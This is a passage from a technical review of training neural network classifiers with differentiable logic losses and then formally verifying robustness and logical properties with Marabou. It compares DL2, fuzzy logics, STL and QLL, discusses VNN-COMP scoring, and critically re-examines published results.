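The proved share also varies between training runs. When 500 images are verified, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points for a given trained network, but retraining from a different random start can change the share far more. In the 2026 paper, DL2's proved share for classification robustness on MNIST averaged 10.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Five nonnegative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is about 49 and the other four are close to zero, so a single run would have given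 a share of either almost zero or about half. The 2024 tables don't report the spread between runs, so small differences in them are hard to interpret.

Reporting the best result from several points in training also raises the figure. For their attack-based results in 2024, Flinkow and colleagues chose from the last 5 of 50 passes through the data, reporting the one with the highest product of accuracy and attack-based satisfaction. If a figure varies independently from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average about 2.3 points above the typical value. This choice also favors passes where the attack happened to fail. Choosing the pass on a separate validation set would avoid the inflation from random variation, but it would still favor passes where the attack failed.

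For a global property, a verifier gives one verdict for the whole region, so a network fails even if it violates the condition in only a small part of it. The share of data points around which a property is proved does reflect partial success. But the boxes around test images fill a negligible part of the input space, so a proof for 99% of them leaves nearly all possible inputs unchecked.

Researchers can report the tightest threshold for which the proof succeeds instead of a pass or fail. Kessler and colleagues did this with the drone's distance from its target path. The measure can reveal an improvement even when every network would fail at the threshold engineers want, but the result needs to be compared with that threshold. It also doesn't show whether the proof failed at tighter values because of a counterexample or a time-out.

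### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images for which a verifier proves that the correct label gets the highest score everywhere in the box. The box includes the original image, so certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Verified satisfaction equals verified accuracy only if the property is classification robustness with the true label and undecided cases count as failures. Many properties don't require a correct label. For instance, standard robustness requires only that the network's output stay close to its output on the original image. A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies this property everywhere, but it classifies only 10% of images correctly if there are ten equally common classes.

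Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare the output with the network's own original output. They argue that the prediction loss already penalises wrong labels, so a logic loss that also penalises them mixes accuracy with robustness. This design is reasonable, but it means that high verified satisfaction has to be read together with accuracy.

The verification rate can be much higher than accuracy when the property only sets a threshold for the true-class score. In the 2026 experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the verifier proved this property for 99.0% of the images when networks were trained with QLL, but the networks' accuracy was 86.7%. If the images used for verification are typical of the test set, at least 12% of images had a proof but were misclassified.

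Certified accuracy also depends on the denominator. If a network labels 90% of images correctly and the verifier proves robustness for half of those, its certified accuracy is 45%. Researchers who verify only the correctly labelled images would report 50%.

### How the verification competition keeps score

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, ranks verifiers, not networks. Its rules are still a useful comparison because the organisers have had to decide how to score time-outs and wrong answers. Under the current rules, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing for a time-out, an error or an answer of "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer,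 so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 93.75% (150/160).

The best verifier on each set of problems scores 100 for that set, and the others score in proportion. The points per case were the same the year before, when the organisers stopped giving a bonus for speed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped fifth and sixth place that year.

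Usually no one knows the right answer in advance. When two verifiers disree, a reported violation counts as correct only if its counterexample proves valid when checked. In earlier years the organisers allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One verifier might prove the original property while another found a violation just outside the input box.

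In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that reported the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against verifiers that had reported a proof.

This check doesn't catch a false proof unless another entrant finds a counterexample. One entrant in 2026, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its sampling and optimisation find no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. Experiments on logic losses typically use only one verifier, so there are no other results to compare against. Attacking every case the verifier reports as proved would be a substitute that takes little effort, because a single successful attack would reveal an error.

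The competition's results are not satisfaction rates. A verifier that handled network A as in the table would have solved 70% of the cases, although it proved the property in only 30%. The people who propose the problems also filter them. For a set based on vision transformers, they removed images for which PGD found a counterexample or a simple method easily found a proof, which left mostly hard cases.

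The share of cases left undecided can reflect the verifier as well as the networks. α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, and Marabou did not enter in either year. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou for their 2026 experiments because it accepts more general properties than some other verifiers. For simpler properties such as classification robustness, a faster verifier might settle many of the cases that Marabou left undecided after 30 seconds.

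### What to report

For others to be able to compare their results, researchers need to give:

- the numbers of proved, refuted and undecided cases, out of all the cases they tried
- the exact property, and the radius in training and in the proof
- the verifier, its time limit and the hardware
- which data points they verified, with attack results on the same points
- the number of training runs, the spread between them, and how they chose the final network from each run
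- ordinary accuracy, and whether the property requires a correct label

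## Whether the property trained is the property proved

A developer who trains with a logic loss usually states the property twice, once as a loss and once as a query for the verifier. If the two statements differ, training on the loss may do little to help prove the query. Even if they match, the network may satisfy the property in an unintended way, which would make a valid proof of little use.

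### Four kinds of robustness

Casadio and colleagues compared four definitions of robustness. Each sets a condition that must hold for every x within radius ε of a data point x₀ with true label y.

| Property | Condition for every x in the box |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | y gets the highest score in f(x) |
| Strong classification robustness | the score of y in f(x) is at least η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ |
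| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ |

The distances here are the largest change in any one pixel or any one score.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because x is never further than ε from x₀. The reverse is not true, because standard robustness allows the output to jump by δ right next to x₀, where Lipschitz robustness allows almost no change. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other class can then reach η.

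Neither label-based property implies standard or Lipschitz robustness, or follows from them. Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label can flip to 9 although the output has barely changed. If a small change instead raises it to 91%, the label stays the same but the output changes a lot. Casadio and colleagues prefer standard and Lipschitz robustness, partly because the label-based properties can contradict each other. If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their boxes overlap, and no network can give both labels in the overlap.

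For confident predictions, limiting how far the scores move also keeps the label fixed. If no score moves by more than δ within the box, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2δ, so a correct label that leads by more than 2δ at x₀ keeps its lead throughout the box.

### Training for one property and proving another

Casadio and colleagues trained four small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and four on a ten-class set of German traffic signs. On each dataset, they trained one network on the data alone and the other three with an added DL2 loss, one each for strong classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness. They didn't train a network for classification robustness itself, because its definition uses argmax to find the highest score, and argmax isn't differentiable. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the true class's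 score with the score of each other class.

Marabou then tried to prove three of the properties on 200 test images, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage proved.

| Dataset | Property proved | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
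| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for Lipschitz robustness never led to a proof of Lipschitz robustness, though some of these failures may be time-outs, because Casadio and colleagues say the property is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. It did lead to more proofs of standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to prove.

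The comparison doesn't quite support that advice. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz loss penalises any output change above 1, while the standard loss penalises only changes above 10. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

A network can also satisfy standard or Lipschitz robustness by shrinking its scores. Dividing every score by 100 divides every change in score by 100 but leaves every label unchanged. Shrinking the scores doesn't help a network satisfy classification robustness, so the rise from 1.5% to 34.0% on Fashion-MNIST is better evidence than the 100% result that the labels became more stable. On the traffic signs, the corresponding rise was only from one image to nine.

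Training for strong classification robustness added one proof of classification robustness on each dataset, which could easily be chance. Strong classification robustness implies the property Marabou checked only when a network outputs probabilities. These networks output raw scores clipped to between −100 and 100, so one class can score above the 0.52 threshold while another scores higher.

### What the tools change

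The clipping was there because Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Flinkow and colleagues met the same limit in 2024, so they replaced DL2's requirement that the true class have a probability of at least 0.52 with a requirement that its raw score be at least 3. The new condition leaves out the other nine scores, which also affect the probability.

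A closer substitute is available. If the true class's raw score leads each of nine rivals by at least 2.28, its probability is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-2.28}}\approx 0.52$$

This condition is somewhat stricter than the original, but it is a list of linear comparisons, which Marabou can check.

Flinkow and colleagues also trained networks for standard robustness, and on MNIST the best of them withstood the attack for 93.5% of the images. They did not try to prove this property because it compares two runs of the network, on x₀ and on x. But x₀ is fixed in a local property, so a program can compute f(x₀) beforehand and put the numbers into the query. Casadio and colleagues had already proved standard robustness with Marabou, and Kessler and colleagues later checked an equivalent property on their drone controllers. A proof needs two copies of the network only if x₀ also ranges over a region.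 *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) presents an algorithm for properties that apply the same network several times.

Input scaling is easier to overlook. If a program divides pixel values by 0.3 before passing them to the network, a radius of 0.1 in the network's units is only 0.03 in pixel values. A developer who forgets this when writing the query will prove robustness to changes less than a third as large as intended.

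The input region used in training can also differ from the one used in the proof. Many training programs search only a box with equal sides around each data point, which doesn't fit global properties. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) adapts PGD to search boxes of any proportions, so that training can cover the same region as the proof.

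### One text for both the loss and the query

Vehicle is a language for writing a property once and generating both the loss and the verifier's queries from it. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it on a simulated car that must stay on a straight road in a changing cross-wind. A network reads the car's current and previous distance from the centre line, x and y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. The proof that the car stays on the road requires v + 2x − y to be between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres.

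The network doesn't take metres, though. It takes the rescaled inputs x′ = (x + 4)/8 and y′ = (y + 4)/8. The developer writes the property in metres and the rescaling as a separate function, and Vehicle combines them. The input region becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625 for both inputs. Substituting x = 8x′ − 4 and y = 8y′ − 4 turns the condition into

$$2.75 \;<\; v+16x'-8y' \;<\; 5.25$$

Marabou gets two queries, one for each end of this range. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

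For training, Vehicle uses the bounds on x and y from the same text to define the region to search for violations, and it translates the condition on v into the loss, using DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics. Vehicle can also export the proved property to the proof assistant Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues used it to prove that the car never leaves the road. The export includes a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes exports to other proof assistants.

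Daggitt and colleagues proved that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent. This removes a source of error, because people make mistakes when they copy formulas by hand. For example, a table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps two of DL2's operators, giving "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition.

The equivalence only concerns which loss values count as "true", and training may never reach them. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. It rejects any property that Marabou can't handle, such as one with a nonlinear condition, so it still excludes softmax. Researchers may also use only part of Vehicle. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues used it to generate their queries but not their losses, so the equivalence proof didn't cover their experiment.

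Nor can Vehicle tell whether the property is worth proving.

### Satisfying a threshold by raising every score

The property that Flinkow and colleagues verified in 2024 requires a raw score of at least 3 for the true class. A network can satisfy this trivially by adding 10 to every score. The property then holds wherever the true class's score was originally at least −7, even where another class scores higher.

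This probably explains why the baseline scored so well. It was not trained for the property, yet it withstood the attack on 79.7% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.4. A different baseline network, tested for standard robustness at the same radius, scored 0.02%.

Flinkow and colleagues suggest also requiring every other score to be below the threshold, which would raise the number of queries per image from 1 to 10. Their 2026 paper has a neater solution, which is to write classification robustness as comparisons between scores. Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which is higher. The choice of property matters a great deal. STL did very well on the threshold property but led to no proofs of classification robustness on MNIST, though the larger radius used for classification robustness (0.2 instead of 0.1) must account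 for some of the difference.

### Making the premise false

When A concerns the network's outputs, training can also satisfy "if A then B" vacuously, by making A false. The 2024 paper by Flinkow and colleagues contains two clear cases.

The even-odd property was meant to teach a network that even digits resemble each other, as do odd digits. Under its first rule, if the even digits together get at least 60% of the probability, then the even digits other than the true one must get at least three times as much as all the odd digits. A second rule swaps "even" and "odd". The two totals can't both reach 60%, so at least one rule is vacuously true for any given input. On a balanced dataset, each should be vacuously true about half the time.

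With the Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach, smoothed Reichenbach and Yager implications, the rule for even digits was never vacuous and the rule for odd digits always was. (The paper's explanation reverses this.) The networks gave the even digits at least 60% of the probability on every image, including images of odd digits, which they could still classify correctly. For example, a network would correctly label a 3 if it gave 25% to "3" and 15% to each of the five even digits. The odd digits would have only 25% in total, so the odd rule wouldn't apply. The even digits would have 75%, exactly three times as much, so the even rule would hold.

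These four networks withstood the attack for more than 99.5% of the images, compared with 25.2% for the baseline, and their accuracy stayed at about 91%. Neither figure shows that, for odd digits, the networks had learned nearly the opposite of what was intended. With Gödel's logic, the two rules were vacuous 94.5% and 95.0% of the time, so both were vacuous at once at least 89% of the time. That network mostly kept both totals below 60%.

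The class-similarity property was visibly harmful. It consists of ten rules for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One rule is "if the probability of cat is at least 10%, then dog is at least as probable as frog".

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Withstood attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| DL2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Gödel | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| Goguen | 52.5 | 79.7 |
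| Łukasiewicz | 18.7 | 97.1 |
| Yager | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Smoothed Reichenbach | 16.1 | 9.5 |
| Kleene-Dienes, max(1 − a, b) | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Reichenbach | 13.1 | 13.3 |

Five logics reduced accuracy to between 13% and 19%, not far above the 10% that a network would get by giving every photograph the same label. A network that does this can satisfy all ten rules. If it always ranks "ship" first and "airplane" second, the rules for ships and airplanes hold and the other eight hold vacuously. Four of the five networks were also less robust to attack than the baseline.

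The way the logics score a false premise may explain why DL2 avoided the drop in accuracy. If the network gives a photograph of a truck 5% for cat, 1% for dog and 3% for frog, the cat rule holds because its premise, that cat is at least 10%, is false. DL2 therefore gives a loss of 0. The fuzzy comparison makes the premise true to degree 0.67 and the conclusion, that dog is at least as probable as frog, true to degree 0.5. Reichenbach's formula then gives a loss of 0.33, which training can reduce by lowering the cat probability further. Nine in ten photographs show no cat, so most of the pressure on that probability comes from photographs that have nothing to do with the rule. Gödel's formula gives the premise no gradient, which fits its much smaller drop in accuracy.

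He, Dai and Li describe the same mechanism in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022). They trained a small network with the single rule "if blue, then circle", and it stopped classifying anything as blue. They also showed that smoothing Reichenbach's formula doesn't remove the bias, because the smoothed value still rises whenever the original does.

### Remedies for vacuous satisfaction

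He et al. propose giving less weight to examples with a low logic loss, because they expect these to be mostly irrelevant to the rule. One version ignores every loss below a threshold, and another squares the losses. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs arranged as sums, with each class standing for a digit and rules such as "if the first two are 1 and 5, the last two are 0 and 6". With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and 85.8% with the threshold. On a second task, with weaker rules linking 100 classes to 20 broader groups, accuracy reached at most 23.6% with their methods, compared with 23.0% for a network trained without any rules.

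The remedy also depends on irrelevant examples having low losses. The truck photograph's loss of 0.33 isn't low, so the remedy might not have fixed the class-similarity networks.

DL2 can also satisfy rules vacuously. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels of all the sixes in MNIST and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the image is a 6. The DL2 network satisfied the rule for 91.3% of the sixes, but only because it did not classify the rotated images as 9s, and it never recognised a six. The missing labels probably explain the difference from CIFAR-10, where the prediction loss penalised the network for failing to recognise cats, since nothing penalised this network for failing to recognise sixes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in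 Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) likewise describes the problem as worst when rules provide most of the supervision.

DL2 multiplies the losses of "not A" and "B". Li and colleagues instead take a weighted average and adjust the weights gradually during training, so that the network doesn't have to settle immediately on whichever part is easier. Their network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and its overall accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 89.3% for DL2. Their method also changes the balance between the logic loss and the prediction loss, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

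Neither He and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran a verifier, and Flinkow and colleagues didn't verify the even-odd or class-similarity properties. It is therefore unknown whether these remedies lead to more proofs or more meaningful ones. A verifier can at least detect a vacuous proof of "if A then B" by also proving that A is false throughout the box.

Developers can often avoid the problem by making the premise depend on the data instead of the outputs. The clothing and footwear property in the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues applies to images whose labels are kinds of clothing or footwear, and training can't change those labels. The cat rule could become "for every image labelled cat, dog scores at least as high as frog". This version no longer covers other images that the network misclassifies as cats, but the network can't satisfy it by never predicting cat.

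## Head-to-head comparisons of the logics on proved properties

Few researchers have trained the same network with different logics and then run a verifier on each result. For the first side-by-side test, in 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues built the main logics into Vehicle, trained a two-layer MNIST classifier for standard robustness with each, and varied the weight of the logic loss against the prediction loss. They measured accuracy and how often the property held, but did not run a verifier. They also drew inputs at random instead of searching for violations, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the property could be proved. They called the tests preliminary.

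The comparisons that include a verifier come from Thomas Flinkow of Maynooth University and several collaborators. They don't settle how the logics rank, and in February 2026 Affeldt and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which logic suits this kind of training.

### One threshold on MNIST

Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one on the data alone, one with DL2 and one with a fuzzy logic. The network has two convolutional layers with four and eight filters, a hidden layer of 16 units and ten outputs. They trained the DL2 and fuzzy-logic versions at radius 0.4 for the threshold property, which requires a raw score of at least 3 for the true class. They then used Marabou to try to prove this property for 500 random test images at five radii, allowing 30 seconds per image.

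The property is a single comparison, with no "and", "or" or "implies", so every fuzzy logic gives the same loss and one network represents them all. The experiment therefore compares only two ways of penalizing a shortfall. DL2's loss falls at the same rate whatever the score. The fuzzy loss is flat when the score is negative, has a slope of 0.67 when the score is 0, and has a slope of only 0.17 just below the threshold.

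Recalculated over all 500 images, the counts of proved, refuted and undecided cases are as follows.

| Radius | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

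Training with either logic made the property true for more images, not just easier to prove. However the undecided cases are resolved, the property holds at radius 0.1 for at most 304 images on the baseline network and at least 495 on each of the two networks trained with a logic. At radius 0.4, Marabou found a counterexample for every image on the baseline network.

It is unclear whether the DL2 network or the fuzzy-logic network satisfies the property more often. At radius 0.4, the property holds for between 73 and 217 images on the DL2 network and between 27 and 234 on the fuzzy one. DL2 has 46 more proofs but also 17 more refutations. At the smaller radii, the refuted counts differ by at most four images, so the two networks may satisfy the property about equally often. They differ mostly in how many of the remaining cases Marabou could finish in 30 seconds. The attack found no counterexample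 on either network, so it doesn't narrow the ranges. Rerunning the 351 undecided cases at radius 0.4 with a longer time limit or a faster verifier might narrow them.

Even a complete set of verdicts would cover only one network per logic. The gap at radius 0.4 is 9 points, while in the 2026 experiments DL2's proved share on a similar threshold property had a standard deviation of about 10 points between training runs. Flinkow and colleagues sensibly don't name a better logic here and claim only that training with either one improves verified satisfaction.

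On a poster about the same experiment, Flinkow and colleagues concluded that such training gives some formal guarantees but not strong ones. That is fair at the training radius, where the best network has proofs for 15% of the images. At half that radius, both networks have proofs for about three quarters of the images, compared with fewer than 1% for the baseline. To get proofs at a given radius, it is therefore probably better to train at a larger one.

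### Interim results on dice

The group's next experiments used a property that can show how the logics differ in combining conditions, which a threshold on one score can't do. The data are 340 small colour photographs of dice, each showing three faces, and the network has to identify which of the six faces are visible. Opposite faces of a die are never visible together, so the property forbids the network from predicting both.

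Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan reported the first results in a poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, for networks trained at a radius of 16/255. Marabou proved the property for none of the 69 test photographs on the baseline network or on those trained with DL2, Gödel's logic or the product logic with Reichenbach's implication. On the network trained with the new logic introduced in the poster, it proved the property for 66 and left 3 undecided. This logic, a forerunner of QLL, already used log-sum-exp for "and" and "or", and smoothed each comparison so that its gradient never quite reaches zero.

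A later talk, *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026), added STL in January, and a second, *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026), gave new figures in March. The table shows their results alongside those from the May paper on QLL, which averages over five runs. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

| Report | Radius | Baseline | DL2 | STL | New logic or QLL |
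|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January talk | 4/255 | 25.9% | 83.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| January talk | 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| March talk | 4/255 | 20.6% | 51.5% | – | 100% |
| March talk | 8/255 | 0% | 16.2% | – | 100% |
| March talk | 16/255 | 0% | 1.5% | – | 91.2% |
| May paper | 4/255 | 12.4% | 13.5% | 71.5% to 82.4% | 69.7% to 82.9% |

DL2's result at 4/255 fell from 83.8% to 51.5% to 13.5% within five months. The small training set of 272 photographs may have contributed, as may differences in training radius. The May networks were trained at 4/255 and the poster's at 16/255, while the talks don't give the radius. The talks also give no spread between runs, so their figures may describe single networks. No single figure from the poster or the talks is very reliable, but the ranking of the logics is more consistent, with the group's own logic first or tied for first every time.

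The January figures also suggest that the two logics differ at larger radii than the May paper tested, which were 4/255 and half that. At 4/255, STL was almost level with the new logic, as in the paper. At 16/255, STL fell to 1.8%, with 11 photographs undecided, while the new logic stayed above 90%. If the January result holds up, the two logics may be equal only where the property is fairly easy to satisfy.

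### Five runs per logic

The May 2026 paper is the most complete comparison. Flinkow and colleagues trained five networks per logic from different random starts, using 100 passes through the data and the same training settings for every logic. They then verified the networks with Marabou under the same time limit as in 2024. The proved shares on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are consistent with a sample of 100 images per network, so each image would count for one percentage point.

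The first table covers three properties of image classifiers. The threshold is 0.7 on MNIST and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Each cell gives the percentage proved, its standard deviation across runs, and the percentage undecided in brackets. Yager's logic uses r = 2, STL uses ν = 5 and QLL uses p = 5.

| Logic | Threshold, MNIST | Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | Classification robustness, MNIST | Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | Clothing and footwear |
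|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 ± 1.9 (14.2) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.6) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.0) | 19.0 ± 0.0 (1.8) |
| DL2 | 24.2 ± 10.3 (29.2) | 15.2 ± 9.3 (17.8) | 10.4 ± 21.6 (26.4) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (12.0) | 31.0 ± 19.0 (36.6) |
| Gödel | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.4) | – | – |
| Łukasiewicz | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.2) | – | – |
| Product | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.5) | – | – |
| Yager | – | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 (0.2) | – | – |
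| STL | 93.4 ± 9.4 (6.6) | 99.0 ± 1.0 (1.0) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (4.0) | 0.0 ± 0.0 (1.6) | 25.8 ± 11.9 (35.0) |
| QLL | 93.4 ± 9.4 (6.6) | 99.0 ± 1.0 (1.0) | 46.0 ± 23.2 (30.0) | 23.2 ± 9.6 (36.8) | 87.2 ± 12.3 (12.0) |

The radius is 0.2 for classification robustness and 0.1 for the clothing and footwear property. For the threshold property, it is 0.1 on MNIST, but for Fashion-MNIST the paper gives 0.1 in its results and 0.2 in its list of settings.

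The second table covers the dice at a radius of 4/255. "Not both" is the property from the talks. "Exactly one" also requires the network to predict at least one face from each opposite pair, which is right for photographs that show three faces.

| Logic | Not both | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 ± 12.1 (5.6) | 6.2 ± 6.2 (5.6) |
| DL2 | 13.5 ± 16.2 (4.4) | 3.2 ± 3.0 (6.5) |
| Gödel | 12.4 ± 12.1 (5.6) | 2.9 ± 4.2 (10.3) |
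| Łukasiewicz | 12.4 ± 12.1 (5.6) | 5.9 ± 6.2 (8.1) |
| Product | 12.9 ± 13.2 (4.4) | 3.4 ± 3.4 (10.3) |
| Yager | 11.8 ± 11.3 (6.2) | 3.4 ± 3.1 (6.4) |
| STL | 73.5 ± 19.0 (0.9) | 10.6 ± 9.1 (4.4) |
| QLL | 69.7 ± 17.4 (2.4) | 14.7 ± 10.3 (5.9) |

The baseline's standard deviation of 0.0 on clothing and footwear may be a mistake. It means that all five networks had proofs for exactly 19 images, yet the same networks varied by 11 points at half the radius. Some runs also seem to be missing. Five runs on the 68 test photographs of dice give 340 verdicts, and no whole number of proofs out of 340 rounds to the 3.4% reported for the product and Yager logics on "exactly one". Three runs would give 204 verdicts, and seven proofs out of 204 rounds to 3.4%.

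### Whether QLL wins on every property

Flinkow and colleagues state that, on every constraint they tested, networks trained with QLL were proved to satisfy the specification at substantially higher rates than networks trained with any competing logic. Their results support this for classification robustness and for clothing and footwear, but not for the other constraints.

STL and QLL have identical figures in every column for the threshold property. Their losses are the same when the property is a single comparison, so the two rows in effect report one experiment.

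On "not both", STL is ahead at the setting in the table, 73.5% to 69.7%. With each logic at its best setting, QLL is ahead, 82.9% to 82.4%. Both gaps are far smaller than the spread between runs.

On "exactly one", QLL has the highest average, 14.7%, but that is only 10 of 68 photographs, compared with about 7 for STL, 4 for the baseline and 2 for DL2. QLL leads STL by 4 points, with a standard error of about 6 over five runs each. DL2's average is below the baseline's, but only by about one standard error, which is not good evidence that DL2 did harm. It is safer to conclude that no logic taught this property well.

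"Exactly one" may be more difficult to satisfy than "not both" because it also rules out predicting neither face. A network can avoid predicting two opposite faces by lowering all its scores, but then it sometimes predicts neither. QLL's soft "or", which can treat a narrowly false alternative as true, may also have hurt the results. The paper reports only p = 5 on this property, so we can't tell from it whether a harder "or" would have helped.

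STL reached a verification success rate of 99.0% on one threshold property and over 70% on "not both". Capucci and colleagues are therefore too harsh on STL when they cite the same experiments as showing that a low loss doesn't lead to good verification results with any of the most popular logics.

### Where the order holds up

Undecided cases matter much less here than in the 2024 comparison, where they left the ranking open. On clothing and footwear, DL2's average would be 67.6% if the property held in every undecided case, well below the 87.2% proved for QLL. On classification robustness for MNIST, DL2 could reach at most 36.8%, compared with at least 46.0% for QLL. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures are 12.0% and 23.2%. These properties therefore hold more often with QLL than with DL2, rather than only being proved more often, at least on average over these networks.

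Variation between runs weakens one of the three results. On MNIST classification robustness, QLL leads DL2 by 36 points, with a standard error of about 14. DL2's average comes from a single network that scored about 49%, slightly above QLL's average. DL2 can evidently produce a good network for this property, but it did so in only one of five runs. QLL's lead on clothing and footwear is more than five standard errors.

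The zeros on classification robustness come from networks violating the property, not from time-outs. For each fuzzy logic, Marabou found counterexamples for at least 99.5% of the images on average, and for STL it found them for 96%. A faster verifier could not prove the property for these images.

The fuzzy logics did no better elsewhere in the paper. They appear in three of its seven combinations of property and dataset, and never have a clearly higher proved share than the baseline. On "not both", the results for Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's logics match the baseline's exactly in both average and spread, including at half the radius. Most likely, these losses gave no usable gradient, so training produced the baseline networks again. If so, the result provides little evidence about what happens when a fuzzy loss does work.

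This helps reconcile the two papers. In the 2024 paper, the fuzzy loss raised the proved share from under 1% to 74% at radius 0.2. The property was the threshold, which is easy to satisfy, and an adaptive method set the weight of the loss. Fuzzy logics can lead to more proofs on an easy property, but there is no evidence that they can on a harder one.

### Settings and radius

The 2026 paper varied STL's constant ν and QLL's constant p on two properties.

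| Constant (ν or p) | STL, clothing and footwear | QLL, clothing and footwear | STL, not both | QLL, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 ± 16.0 (34.4) | 97.4 ± 2.5 (2.0) | 82.4 ± 18.9 (0.3) | 77.9 ± 3.9 (1.5) |
| 2 | 27.2 ± 15.0 (35.4) | 90.4 ± 12.6 (8.2) | 73.8 ± 16.8 (4.4) | 82.9 ± 7.2 (1.2) |
| 5 | 25.8 ± 11.9 (35.0) | 87.2 ± 12.3 (12.0) | 73.5 ± 19.0 (0.9) | 69.7 ± 17.4 (2.4) |
| 10 | 26.6 ± 11.7 (34.8) | 88.0 ± 11.4 (10.4) | 71.5 ± 19.4 (2.1) | 72.1 ± 11.9 (2.6) |

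QLL beats STL on clothing and footwear with every constant tested, and its worst result is about three times STL's best. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that STL does worse because its gradients differ from those of a true maximum, while QLL's stay close. But STL's proved share doesn't rise as ν grows, even though its gradients get closer to those of the maximum. QLL did best on this property at p = 1, where its "and" is furthest from a maximum. Closeness to the maximum therefore looks like the wrong explanation, although the spreads are wide and the paper tested only four values.

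The verification radius matters more. Verifying at half the training radius raises DL2's proved share on the MNIST threshold property from 24.2% to 95.6%, compared with 100% for STL and QLL. On clothing and footwear, DL2's share rises from 31.0% to 85.6%, compared with over 99% for QLL. Much of the newer logics' advantage on these properties is therefore in the outer part of the box. A developer might get that advantage with DL2 by training at twice the radius needed, though neither paper tested this directly against QLL.

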